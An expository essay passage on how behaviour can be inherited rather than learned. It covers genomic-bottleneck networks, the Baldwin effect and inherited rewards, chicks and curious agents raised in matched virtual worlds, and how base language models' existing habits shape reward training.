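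### Packing a large network into a small one

In one model, each unit in an artificial network has a label, typically ten binary digits long, representing the mixture of molecules on a nerve cell's surface. A second, much smaller network takes the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces all the large network's weights. The small network represents the genome. It has too few weights to store each of the large network's weights separately, so it has to encode regularities in them.

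Training went round a loop, 500 times in the simplest case:

1. Train the large network briefly on its task.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it can.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the small network's version, and start again.

The researchers then tested the large network with the weights it got from the small one, before any further training.

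| Task | Compression | Correct before training | Correct with random weights | Correct when fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 10% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 10% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 10% | 89% |

In the first row, 1,973 numbers generate a network with 636,010 weights. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, the network did no better than chance, so the arrangement of the weights mattered, not just their general size.

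The method also worked for behaviour learned from reward. In BeamRider, a video game in which the player shoots down enemy ships, the network played its first game nearly as well as a trained one, even when its 3.3 million weights were compressed about 3,500-fold, to fewer than 1,000 numbers. At 32 bits each, those numbers would fill about one part in 200,000 of the human genome. A simulated cheetah was harder to compress, and the main results for it use only 4.9-fold compression. But it ran forwards in a conventional way on its first attempt, whereas cheetahs that started from random weights often learned to tumble on their heads or slide along on their backs.

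The networks inherited fairly narrow abilities. Those with inherited weights for photographs started at a higher level but improved no faster than a network with random starting weights that had reached the same level. Inherited weights for digits slightly slowed a network that had to learn to recognise clothes, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. Weights for the first two layers of the photograph network helped with a new task, reading house numbers, but weights for its last two layers hindered it.

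A larger difficulty is the second step of the loop, which copies what a network has learned during its life into its genome. Real genomes can't do this. Shuvaev and colleagues call the step biologically unrealistic but think its net effect resembles ordinary evolution. Their experiment shows that very short genomes for competent behaviour exist, but not whether selection could find them without this step.

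Related work has relaxed some of the model's assumptions. In *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024), the genome specifies only the probabilities of connections between cell types, so individuals with the same genes develop different wiring, as happens in fruit flies. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues built networks for memory tasks, such as working out whether the last n digits of a sequence contain an odd number of ones. They added a module for each increase in n, and a small network generated the connections between modules. With modules of 80 units and n up to 40, training those connections directly would require adjusting about 243,000 weights. The small network needed far fewer, and their number hardly grew as n increased. In networks with small modules,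 the generated connections also withstood random damage better. Hamidi and colleagues still trained the output connections in the usual way, so the generated wiring supports learning but does not produce the finished behaviour by itself.

*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) reports nearly the opposite of the result with the photographs. Its networks went through simulated selection combined with learning during life. They performed about as well as ordinary networks at first, but reached the best performance after a little further training. Inherited starting weights can therefore provide competence or a readiness to learn, and showing that a network has one does not show that it has the other.

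### When hardcoding beats learning

If learning were free, an animal might as well learn everything. But it takes time and energy and sometimes involves dangerous mistakes, which are the costs that *Evolution, Learning, and Instinct*, a journal editorial, lists. Shuvaev and colleagues put the danger into a simple model. On each occasion, an animal's chance of still being alive is multiplied by

1 − α(1 − c),

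where c is how often it responds correctly and α is how deadly a mistake is.

Take α = 0.1. An animal that inherits a 94% success rate and never improves has an 89% chance of surviving 20 occasions. Another starts at 10% and learns steadily, reaching 98% by the twentieth occasion. Its chance is only 39%, although it ends up as the better performer. From then on it does slightly better on each occasion, but it would need about 200 more to make up the lost ground. Few mice meet that many hawks. (The model leaves out a good deal. As its makers admit, it does not explain why young mammals are helpless for so long.)

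Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out more generally when an agent should give up learning. Their agent lives for T turns and on each turn chooses between two arms of a slot machine. The safe arm always pays 0. The risky arm's average payment is fixed within a life but differs between lives, following a bell curve centred on −1 with spread σₚ. Individual payments vary around that average with spread σₗ. A large σₚ means that the world differs a lot between lives, and a large σₗ means that the agent needs many tries to estimate the risky arm's average.

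Without noise (σₗ = 0), a single try reveals the risky arm's average reward. That try loses 1 unit of reward on average. If the arm's average reward is above 0, the agent uses that arm for the rest of its life.

| Spread between lives (σₚ) | Chance that the risky arm is better | Average gain per later turn | Shortest life in which trying it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | 237 turns |
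| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 14 turns |
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 4 turns |

In a stable world, exploring is worthwhile only for a long-lived agent. Noise makes exploring less worthwhile, because the agent needs more tries and gives up some reward on each.

Lange and Sprekeler then trained networks with a memory on thousands of such lives. A network's weights stayed fixed during a life, so it could learn only by changing what it held in memory. Between lives, ordinary training adjusted the weights, in place of selection. The networks behaved much as the theory predicted. Where exploring was the better strategy, they tried the risky arm and then settled on the better one. Where σₚ was too small, σₗ too large or life too short, they did not learn during a life and took the safe arm every time, even in lives where the risky arm was better. The switch between these behaviours was abrupt. When they trained 1,000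 networks close to the boundary, where exploring was still slightly better, some networks explored and others never did. Chance differences in training can thus decide whether an agent hardcodes a behaviour.

A maze experiment gave similar results. The maze contained a small reward that was always in the same place, a medium one in one of five places and a large one in one of eleven. Agents trained for short lives repeatedly walked straight to the small reward. Those with longer lives searched for the medium reward, and those with the longest searched for the large one.

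Evolution might be expected to hardcode behaviour that is right for every member of a species. Lange and Sprekeler's results add behaviour that would be worth adapting to the individual's surroundings but takes too long to learn. The mouse's flight from a diving hawk meets all the conditions, since hawks dive in much the same way in every generation, mice live briefly and a first mistake may be fatal. *Complex computation from developmental priors* accordingly lists the response among tasks that seem to be hardcoded into development. These conditions are a reason to think selection should favour hardcoding the response, but they don't show that it has done so. Mice that spent a week in the dark fled less often, so whatever they inherit does not produce the full response without some visual experience.

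### From learned behaviour to instinct

Behaviour is hard to evolve by natural selection if it is useless until every part is in place. Hinton and Nowlan's *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987) showed how learning can help, using an idea now called the Baldwin effect, which James Mark Baldwin and Conwy Lloyd Morgan each proposed in 1896.

They imagined an animal with 20 possible connections in its brain. Only one of the 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, helps the animal, and getting 19 connections right is no better than getting none right. Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms. A 1 makes the connection, which is correct, and a 0 wrongly leaves it out. A question mark leaves the connection to be learned. The animal learns by trying random settings until it finds the good combination, and then it stops.

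According to Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, the simulation had 1,000 animals in each generation, and each animal had 1,000 tries. At the start, half the genes were question marks, a quarter were 1s and a quarter were 0s. A single 0 made success impossible, so only about three of the first 1,000 animals had any chance. Their chance depended on how many connections they had to learn.

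| Connections left to learning (the rest correct) | Average tries needed | Chance of success in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% |

Animals that succeeded earlier were more likely to become parents. Their young inherited their genes, including the question marks, but not the settings the parents had found by learning. Each extra correct gene roughly halved the time needed to succeed, so animals with more 1s tended to succeed sooner, and 1s spread. Without learning, an animal with 15 correct genes would have been no better off than one with none.

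After about 20 generations the 0s had disappeared. Around 20,000 animals had lived by then, compared with the million or so a blind search would need. Simulated evolution without learning never solved the problem. Sexual reproduction made it harder still, because an animal with all 20 genes right would nearly always mate with one that did not have them, and their young would not inherit the combination.

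The behaviour did not become entirely innate. The genes settled at about 55% 1s and 45% question marks, so a typical animal still had to learn nine connections. Hinton and Nowlan explain that selection only weakly favours fixing the last few connections in the genes, because an animal can learn them so quickly. A re-analysis of the model, *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017), likewise found that selection among individuals does not bring the amount of learning to its best value. If real evolution works this way, many behaviours, perhaps including the mouse's flight, should be partly inherited and need a little experience to complete them.

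Hinton and Nowlan deliberately chose an extreme case. They concede that the effect matters only where selection would otherwise have no gradual path to follow, and nobody knows how common such cases are in nature. Learning also cannot make every useless intermediate form useful. Houghton's example is five per cent of an eye, which no amount of practice will turn into a working one.

### Inheriting a reward instead of a response

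In a footnote, Hinton and Nowlan point out that their animals must somehow recognise the good combination when they find it. Like the imaginary songbird, the animals need an inherited way to judge what they try, and this ability has to evolve before learning can guide selection. Hinton and Nowlan also suggest that some properties now specified by genes may once have been goals that an animal's ancestors had to learn to reach.

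Selection can therefore work on what an animal does or on what it finds rewarding. *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) simulated both. Each agent inherited the starting weights of two networks. An action network chose what the agent did and learned during its life, and an evaluation network judged the agent's situation to supply the reward for that learning. The action network's inherited weights could make a response good from the start. The evaluation network's could not, but they could lead agents in different surroundings to learn different behaviour.

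Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, looked for the best reward to inherit. Their agent lived in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and the corners changed from one life to the next. Its fitness was the number of time steps it spent not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving a value to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. With each function, the agent started with no useful behaviour and had 75,000 time steps to learn.

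| State | Best reward found |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

An agent rewarded only for not being hungry did much worse. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone also penalised thirst in a hungry agent. A penalty of 0.04 worked best. Some other reward functions made relieving thirst so attractive that the agent was seldom thirsty but ate too little.

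The water in this world moves between lives, so no gene could specify the way to it, but an inherited dislike of thirst works wherever the water is. Inherited rewards therefore suit goals that stay the same while the means of reaching them vary, and inherited responses suit cases like the hawk, where the means stay the same too. Singh and colleagues found their reward functions by trying all the candidates, not by simulating evolution. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), the agents instead inherit slightly altered copies of their parents' reward functions, use them to learn, and die of hunger or old age, so no outside program has to select the best agents.

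The two kinds of inheritance can also conflict. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) simulated agents that inherited a tendency to mate and then learned from a reward for energy. Mating brought no energy, so this tendency weakened as the agents learned, until the researchers rewarded mating as well. To keep learning from weakening an inherited response, selection has to either supply a matching reward or place the response in a circuit that learning does not change, and Byrnes's division of the brain uses both methods.

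### Measuring a newborn before it learns

An agent's first response can show whether it inherited the response itself or a reward, but only if the test comes before any learning. Such a test is nearly impossible to arrange in an animal but easy in a simulation. It is also useful to test language models before any training on reward, because their weights already contain a great deal by then.

In *Machine Zygote*, Saad Saoud (2026) bred 640 simulated offspring from four founders, each a list of 102 numbers. Every possible pairing of mother and father produced 40 offspring. A simulated process of development turned each offspring's mixed and slightly mutated numbers into a controller for a wheeled body, and the newborn then moved about with learning switched off. The identity of both parents affected five of the six traits measured, including speed and how far the newborn explored. Differences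 between parents and pairings accounted for 36% to 53% of the variation in those five traits.

Resemblance to parents can mislead, so Saad Saoud also recreated 60 newborns with one parent replaced and every random event kept the same. Changing either parent altered the same five traits more than a fresh set of mutations did. Removing the gradual dynamics of development left the newborns' average behaviour much the same, contrary to a prediction that those dynamics would be necessary. The founders were designed rather than evolved, and nobody selected the offspring for anything, so the study shows that untrained behaviour can be inherited but not that it is useful. Its method would work well on agents that have been through selection.

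### Whether selection is another kind of reinforcement

Computer scientists use simulated evolution to solve reinforcement learning problems. The survey *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* describes two main approaches to these problems. One estimates how good each situation is, and the other searches directly among complete ways of behaving, which evolution can do. One could argue from this that reinforcement explains the mouse's flight, but over many generations.

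The mathematics of selection is similar up to a point. Let p be the share of mice that carry a variant for fleeing, and define θ from p as for the agent with one weight. If carriers leave 10% more young than other mice, θ rises by about 0.095 per generation. A variant that one mouse in 1,100 carries (θ = −7) will reach half the population in about 73 generations, unless it is lost by chance first. Selection avoids the slow start of the learning agent that began at −7, because the rare mouse with the variant flees every time. Selection also works even though the other mice die before they can learn.

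Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the two processes differ in more important ways. Selection adjusts genes, which build learners. Each learner then makes its own adjustments, and nearly all of them are lost when it dies. At two updates a second, a human brain would make about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection slightly changes the balance of genes once. People can pass on some of what they learn only through culture. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives this way, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

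Pope was writing about the fear that AI's abilities will suddenly jump as human abilities did. In Pope's view, AI developers do not repeat evolution's arrangement, because they train one large model directly instead of creating and discarding billions of learners. This distinction also matters for the models of inheritance, whether or not Pope is right about AI. The loop that Shuvaev and colleagues used passes each generation's learning to the next, which Pope says evolution cannot do. Hinton and Nowlan's simulation stays within this limit, but it has only 20 connections.

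Pope's figures show that selection is slow and wasteful, but they don't show that it is weak. Seventy-three generations of mice may take only a few decades, and hawks have hunted small mammals for far longer. Counting selection as reinforcement would not help shard theory much, because the theory is about rewards within one person's life. If the rewards went to ancestors instead, the explanation becomes Lorenz's account, in which the species gains information.

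## Chicks and artificial agents raised in matched worlds

Experimenters cannot rerun the selection that shaped a species, but they can control almost everything a young animal sees. Domestic chicks are especially suitable for such experiments because they imprint. In nature they usually become attached to their mother, but in a laboratory they can become attached to a rotating red box.

### What a chick brings to imprinting

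In experiments reviewed in *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026), chicks imprinted on a lit, rotating box or cylinder after 15 minutes with it, and their preference for it lasted at least two days. An hour's exposure did not make the preference stronger, but the preference then held up better when the chicks met a different object the next day. Chicks imprint like this only during a sensitive period in the first days after hatching, and thyroid hormones help control its timing.

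Chicks also have preferences before they have learned about any object. Newly hatched chicks approach a model of a jungle fowl, the wild relative of the domestic chicken, and the head and neck attract them most. This preference appears only after a mild disturbance, such as a person picking the chick up. It is also crude, since chicks will approach a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat, which is a predator. A neurotoxin that impairs imprinting leaves the preference intact, so the two must depend on different mechanisms. The usual explanation is that the early preference brings the chick to a living animal, and imprinting then teaches the chick what that animal looks like. This matches Byrnes's sketch for geese.

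A 2026 study by Maria Loconsole and colleagues at the University of Padua found that chicks also match sounds to shapes as people do with "bouba" and "kiki", according to Scientific American's *‘Mind-blowing’ baby chick study challenges a theory of how humans evolved language*. Byrnes had suggested that four-month-old babies might learn this from months of experience. That cannot explain the result in chicks tested soon after hatching, although chicks can hear sounds in the egg.

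### The same world for chick and agent

*A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* (2015) points out that monkeys, rodents and pigeons need a parent after birth. Seeing the parent could shape how their vision develops. Chicks need no parent, so Justin Wood, Samantha Wood and colleagues can hatch them in darkness and use night-vision goggles to carry them to a white box, 66 cm long and 42 cm wide. Monitors on two opposite walls show the only objects the chick ever sees. The food is loose grain, because a heap of grain, unlike an object, does not keep its shape. A camera and software track the chick day and night, so each bird can complete hundreds of tests.

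The researchers then build a copy of the box in a video game engine and put an artificial agent in it. The agent sees through a camera in its head, learns to move about, and later takes the same tests as the chicks. When a network does worse than an animal, the reason is often unclear, because the two have usually learned from different data. Raising chicks and agents in matching worlds largely removes this difference in what they see after the chicks hatch, but other differences remain, such as the chick's hunger and its three weeks in the egg.

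### Curiosity that leads to company

In the first of these studies, *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (2021), Lee, Wood and Wood put ten agents together in a virtual white room. Each agent had one network that predicted what it would see next and another that chose its actions. The agent's reward was the size of its prediction error, so the most surprising sights earned the most reward. Moving carried a small penalty, and moving backwards carried the largest. There was no reward specifically for being near other agents.

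After a million time steps, the researchers switched learning off and measured the distance from each agent to its nearest neighbour. They divided this by the distance expected if the agents were scattered at random, so a score of 1 means no grouping and lower scores mean tighter groups. The trained agents scored 0.22, compared with about 0.85 for agents that moved at random.

The agents probably grouped because other agents were the least predictable things in the room. In a more natural scene with grass and trees, agents raised together scored 0.40, while agents raised alone scored 1.19 and largely ignored one another. Agents also did not group when the researchers cut the curiosity reward to a tenth of its usual strength.

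Lee and colleagues then raised each agent alone with one moving object, as experimenters do with chicks. In later tests, the agents preferred this object to others of a different colour or shape. Shard theory can explain how a reward for surprise could produce attachment to something familiar. On this account, the reward strengthened a tendency to approach that object, and the tendency remained after the rewards had stopped.

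For this to work, learning has to stop. Lee and colleagues argue that an agent that went on learning would keep looking for new surprises and lose interest in the object. They ran their tests only with learning off, so they did not demonstrate this, but a simple calculation shows why one would expect it. Suppose that the first encounter with an object gives a reward of 1, and that each later encounter is a tenth less surprising than the one before. The agent's tendency to approach the object starts at 0 and moves a fifth of the way towards each new reward. After n encounters, the tendency is

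2 × (0.9ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ).

| Encounters before learning stops | Lasting tendency to approach |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.22 |
| 40 | 0.03 |

An agent that stops learning after six encounters stays attached to the object for life, while one that stops after 40 is barely attached to it. Learning therefore has to stop at about the right time. In the actual study, the object kept changing its movement at random, which would have kept it surprising for longer. Justin Wood said on the podcast Brain Inspired that learning something early and then stopping the learning is "almost non-existent" in AI.

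In the calculation, exposure beyond the sixth encounter only weakens the attachment. Real chicks behave somewhat differently. According to McCabe, they first approach an object, then briefly prefer something slightly different, and with more exposure develop a strong and lasting preference for the familiar object. Patrick Bateson explained this behaviour by two tendencies that grow at different rates, one towards the familiar and one towards slight novelty. The artificial agents have only something like the second tendency. One could test this difference with drugs that extend the sensitive period when injected into a chick's brain on the fourth day. If imprinting is curiosity that stops before the chick tires of its object, chicks given these drugs should begin to lose interest in it.

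### Uniform chicks and varied agents

Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, compared artificial agents directly with chicks from an earlier experiment. Each chick had spent its first week with one object that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. The researchers raised 312 agents in virtual copies of the chicks' boxes, using three kinds of curiosity reward. All the agents had the same network design but different random starting weights.

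One test paired the familiar object with a blank screen. Another paired it with an unfamiliar object and showed the familiar one from 12 viewpoint ranges, 11 of them new. The unfamiliar object always appeared from the angle the subject had grown up with, so on most trials the unfamiliar object looked more like the remembered image, point by point, than the familiar object did.

| | Chicks | Agents |
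|---|---|---|
| Average time near the familiar object, not the blank screen | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised the object from new angles | 87% | 5% |

In the recognition test, 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, apparently because its image was more like the one they knew. Agents spent 67% of their time near the familiar object under the most successful type of curiosity reward and 50%, which is chance, under the least successful.

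Besides scoring low, the agents developed very different habits, even though they had the same design and the same curiosity and were in the same plain room. By contrast, even the least attached chick spent 72% of its time with its object. The agents may have differed partly because an object that repeats the same movement every six seconds soon stops being surprising. Early luck may also matter. Donnelly and Keedwell (2026), in *Discerning Quantity*, tested two learning algorithms on judging number in a different virtual world and found that both tended to stick with the first behaviour that earned a reward.

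### Telling an object from its background

A more specific reward produces much more uniform imprinting. Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024), in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, rewarded agents at each time step by the fraction of their view that the object filled, so an object filling a quarter of the view earned 0.25. Across six versions of the agent, 170 of 180 individuals, or 94%, learned to approach the object. The networks and displays differed from those in the 2023 study, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that a curious agent mainly lacks a more specific reward.

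The reward did not help the agents learn what the object was. Chicks and agents grew up with one turning object that always appeared in front of the same background. The researchers then showed the object on new backgrounds and from new angles, beside an unfamiliar object. The 35 chicks recognised their object under every condition, but none of the types of agent did. Even when both objects appeared on the familiar background, the simplest agents chose between them at random.

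Larger networks, a short-term memory, eyes that respond mainly to movement and ten times as much training did not help. The researchers then gave agents vision networks already trained on huge numbers of images, including one designed to outline objects. Parts of these networks separated the object from the background, but the agents still failed. Garimella and colleagues suspect that the agents had the right features available but could not discover which ones to use. The face-selective units in untrained networks present a similar problem.

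The program that calculated the reward measured the object's size, so it already distinguished the object from its background. But it passed the agent only a single number, and approaching the background earned as much reward as approaching the object. Reward cannot correct a mistake that doesn't lower the reward during training, so chicks must have some other way to avoid this one. Garimella and colleagues suggest that they use movement to pick out objects, because an object moves separately from what is behind it.

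### Learning about shape from one object

Later work has had more success with perception alone. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) trained transformers on 80,000 images of what a chick could see in a box with a single rotating object. The training method links images that occur close together in time. The group also used this method with simulated retinal waves, but these networks learned from views available after hatching.

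The transformers grouped new objects by colour before training. After training, all except the smallest grouped them by shape, as chicks raised in such a box do. Networks that saw the images in shuffled order did not learn to group objects by shape. Nine of ten networks of one size succeeded with the full range of views, but only four of ten did when the simulated chick could not move nearer to the object or further away. Convolutional networks, whose design suits them to images, failed only when the images were shuffled. They succeeded with every restricted set of views, so a suitable inductive bias can replace some experience.

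The transformers' success depended on more than time in the box. The designers programmed the simulated chick to keep its eyes on the object while it walked and to turn its head in every direction when it stopped, whereas a real chick needs a reason to look. The training also randomly removed or altered the colours in many images. In a separate test with video from cameras worn on people's heads, networks trained without these colour changes kept grouping objects by colour. Replacing the colour changes with an artificial retina that registered colour only in a small central area also worked. This solution is more natural, but it relies on a structure that an animal inherits.

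A good model should also fail where chicks fail. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* (2024) reports three experiments in which chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. Pandey, Wood and Wood gave networks the same problem in *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* (2025), and report that transformers match the pattern of chicks' successes and failures at recognising objects better than convolutional networks do. This makes it harder to argue that chicks must inherit a detailed knowledge of shape. It has no bearing on why chicks follow their mothers, because these networks do not choose actions.

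### Objects out of sight

Object permanence is the expectation that things still exist, and keep moving along continuous paths, when out of sight. The psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that babies lack it until eight or nine months old, because younger babies do not search for hidden objects. Studies with easier tasks have since found signs of it in the first few months. By then a baby has seen many things disappear and return, so these studies can't show whether the expectation is learned.

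In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) raised eight chicks that had never seen one thing pass behind another. For four days, each chick saw only a red object moving around a virtual room. The tests began on the fifth day. When the chick approached the object, two screens rose from the virtual floor, one on each side of the object. In the easier test, the object moved behind one of the screens. In the harder test, one screen slid to the middle, covered the object, and carried it back to the side. The object then stayed hidden for two minutes while software recorded where the chick stood.

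In the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen in the easier test, and seven did so in the harder one. The preference was weak in the second minute. In the harder test, a chick that simply went to where it had last seen the object would have stayed in the middle, so the chicks were probably doing more than that.

The researchers then raised eight more chicks, four in each of two worlds. In both worlds, the object repeatedly went behind one of two screens, and up to 20 seconds later the screens dropped. The object was where it had disappeared in the natural world, but always behind the other screen in the unnatural one. The unnatural outcome was just as predictable, but an object moving along a continuous path could not produce it. Each chick saw thousands of these events over four days, without exception.

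The screens stayed up during the tests. All eight chicks spent more of the first minute near the screen where the object had disappeared, although a chick that had learned the unnatural rule should have gone to the opposite screen. The two groups behaved almost identically.

With only four chicks per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the groups. The preferences of these particular birds are not in much doubt, because each chick completed about 1,660 trials on average. The chicks from the unnatural world may also have learned to expect the object on the other side without going there. They had little reason to go, since both screens were on the same 19-inch monitor and a chick at the wrong one was only a few steps from the object when it reappeared.

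Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching. The evidence doesn't quite establish this, because even the chicks that had never seen anything hidden had watched an object move smoothly for four days. That experience seems to matter, since Wood and colleagues note that chicks raised with objects that visibly jump from place to place later do worse at finding hidden ones. So chicks may need to see objects move normally to develop object permanence, even though they don't need to see them hidden and revealed.

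### Three explanations and how to separate them

Wood and colleagues mainly favour an inductive bias as the explanation. On this view, the chick's brain learns from what it sees but learns continuous motion much more easily than teleportation. It extends what it has learned from visible movement to hidden movement, and a few thousand contrary examples are too few to change what it expects. Enough evidence should eventually do so, unless a sensitive period ends first.

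They also suggest that the chick learns about continuity before it hatches. Retinal waves move along continuous paths, much as objects do. If the brain learns from the waves and the relevant connections then stop changing, later evidence will have little effect. This predicts that changing the waves would change what the chick expects.

In *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence* (2024), Byrnes adds the possibility that the behaviour does not come from a learning system at all. Byrnes places it in the superior colliculus, which in birds is called the optic tectum, and proposes that it does the following:

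1. For each part of the visual field, it keeps an estimate of how likely it is that something worth approaching is there.
2. It updates these estimates as new signals arrive from the eyes.
3. If the image in some part of the field moves, it moves the estimate along with it.
4. It directs the animal towards the places with high estimates.

When the object goes behind a screen, the estimate stays at that place for a while, so the chick goes there. In the harder test, the estimate moves with the screen that covers the object. This procedure does not learn, so seeing objects teleport does not change it. It works only because real objects do not teleport, so natural selection would have supplied the information about continuity. The chick would still have to learn which object it wants to approach.

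Byrnes calls this a hunch and could not confirm that the superior colliculus moves its estimates in this way. Some evidence supports it indirectly. Rats without a cortex can swim to a platform they can see, but they fail when it is just below the surface and they must work out its position from distant landmarks. Byrnes also cites a study suggesting that the superior colliculus of rodents constantly tracks which way to run for shelter. If so, it may help guide the fleeing mouse as well as detect the expanding disc.

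The three explanations make different predictions about experiments that nobody in this exchange has carried out.

| Explanation | Scramble the retinal waves in the egg | Show far more teleporting, from the first day | Disable the brain's learning areas after imprinting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive bias | Chick still searches correctly | Chick eventually switches screens | Chick searches badly |
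| Learning before hatching | Chick searches badly | Little effect | Chick may search badly |
| Fixed brainstem procedure | Chick still searches correctly | Little effect, unless learning elsewhere overrides it | Chick still searches correctly |

Scrambling the waves would best test learning before hatching, and disabling the learning areas would best separate the other two explanations, but both experiments need controls. Scrambled waves might damage vision in general, so the chicks would have to show that they can still recognise and approach an object in plain view. Damage to the learning areas could erase the attachment that makes a chick search. McCabe describes a partial solution. One forebrain area is essential for forming the memory of the object, but if surgeons remove its left side soon after imprinting and its right side later, the chick still remembers the object. Other learning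 areas would remain, however, so this operation alone would not separate the two explanations.

One of Byrnes's readers proposed a gentler experiment. A chick's favourite object goes behind one screen, and then a different object comes out and goes behind another. A chick that keeps track of its own object should stay at the first screen, but one that tracks only places and movement might follow the second object. The reader expected the second screen to attract the chick at least somewhat.

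The harm done by visible jumps is hard to explain under all three accounts, but hardest under a fixed procedure, which should not depend on how the chick grew up. Byrnes could answer that the jumps interfere with learning about the object, or with adjustable settings in the brainstem. Learning in the egg also cannot be the full explanation if experience after hatching can undo its effects. A learner with a strong bias fits this result most easily, because jumps in plain view are much clearer evidence against continuous motion than an object that changes place behind a screen.

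### What the agents' designers supplied

Justin Wood, in an article for the International Congress of Infant Studies, describes the group's networks as blank slates. This is reasonable if it means that their starting weights contain no knowledge of objects or companions, but the agents that formed groups also had a reward for surprise, a penalty for moving and a set time when learning stopped. Shard theory can accommodate these additions, but the results do not show that prediction and experience alone produce attachment. In chicks, hormones help determine when the sensitive period ends, and genes probably influence that timing, as they do the reward system.

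An agent's success also doesn't show that an animal has the same motive. The article explains shoaling in fish as a way to reduce surprise, whereas the 2021 agents received more reward when they were surprised. If both explanations can work, opposite motives can lead to the same behaviour, and seeing animals gather isn't enough to tell which motive they have.

Like the virtual fish, the agents do not respond competently at first, whereas a newly hatched chick already prefers things that look or move like an animal. Curiosity can explain how an attachment grows, but a chick seems to need an additional bias to reach its mother on the first day.

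Samantha Wood (2026), in *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence*, now attributes these abilities to general-purpose networks in "structured, domain-optimized bodies". On this account, the network is still general, but some of the inherited structure behind these abilities is in the eyes and limbs. Researchers could use the matched boxes to test how much must be inherited, and where. They could give the curious agents a weak initial tendency to approach moving things, or things with a head, and see whether nearly all of them then imprint, as the chicks do.

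## Language models: what is there before reward training

A language model begins reward training after learning to predict an enormous amount of human text, whereas a curious agent in a virtual chick's box begins with random weights. If the model starts to check its own answers soon after the rewards begin, reward may have created this habit or only made an existing one more frequent. Researchers can investigate this more easily in a model than in an animal, because they can save a copy of the model from before the first reward and test it.

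### The stages of training

Training starts from random weights. In pretraining, the model sees part of a document and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This self-supervised learning produces a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, point out in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that predicting a story well requires a model to represent what the characters believe and want.

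Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Preference optimisation then makes answers that people preferred more likely than answers they rejected. Developers also use reinforcement learning, often on mathematics problems and others whose answers a program can check.

For reinforcement learning, the base model is the starting state, much as inherited weights are for a newborn animal. It makes some responses likely before any reward. But pretraining is itself learning, and it adjusts the same weights that reward training later adjusts. A base model can also store far more than a genome. A model with 6.9 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 110 billion bits, or 17 times as much as the human genome.

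A base model therefore has concepts as well as something like reflexes. Rewards given after pretraining don't face the obstacle Turner described for genes, because the concepts already exist and credit assignment can strengthen computations that use them.

### The same reward for two base models

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes reasoning behaviours as arising spontaneously when a model interacts with its reinforcement learning environment. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) found that whether they arise depends on the model. They gave two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same reward training on Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

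Both models started with similarly low scores. After about 30 of the 250 training steps, Qwen began to write much longer answers and its accuracy rose. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before any reward training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. To test whether this mattered, they taught Llama from worked examples before giving it the same reward training.

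| What Llama learned from before reward training | Result after reward training |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | About 30% |
| Examples with empty or filler reasoning | About 30–35% |
| Examples with all four habits and correct answers | Similar to Qwen |
| Examples with all four habits and wrong answers | Similar to Qwen |
| Mathematical text rich in the habits | Similar to Qwen |
| Mathematical text with few of the habits | Limited improvement |

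The examples with wrong answers are the most informative, because Llama could not have learned correct solutions from them, so the habits must have made the difference. The filler examples rule out the possibility that Llama only needed to write more. In the models that had learned all four habits, reward then strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two.

As with the agent that almost never responds, reward can't strengthen backtracking that never happens. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) reports a similar difference under another reward method. Models that already backtracked discovered new strategies, while the others had limited or mixed gains.

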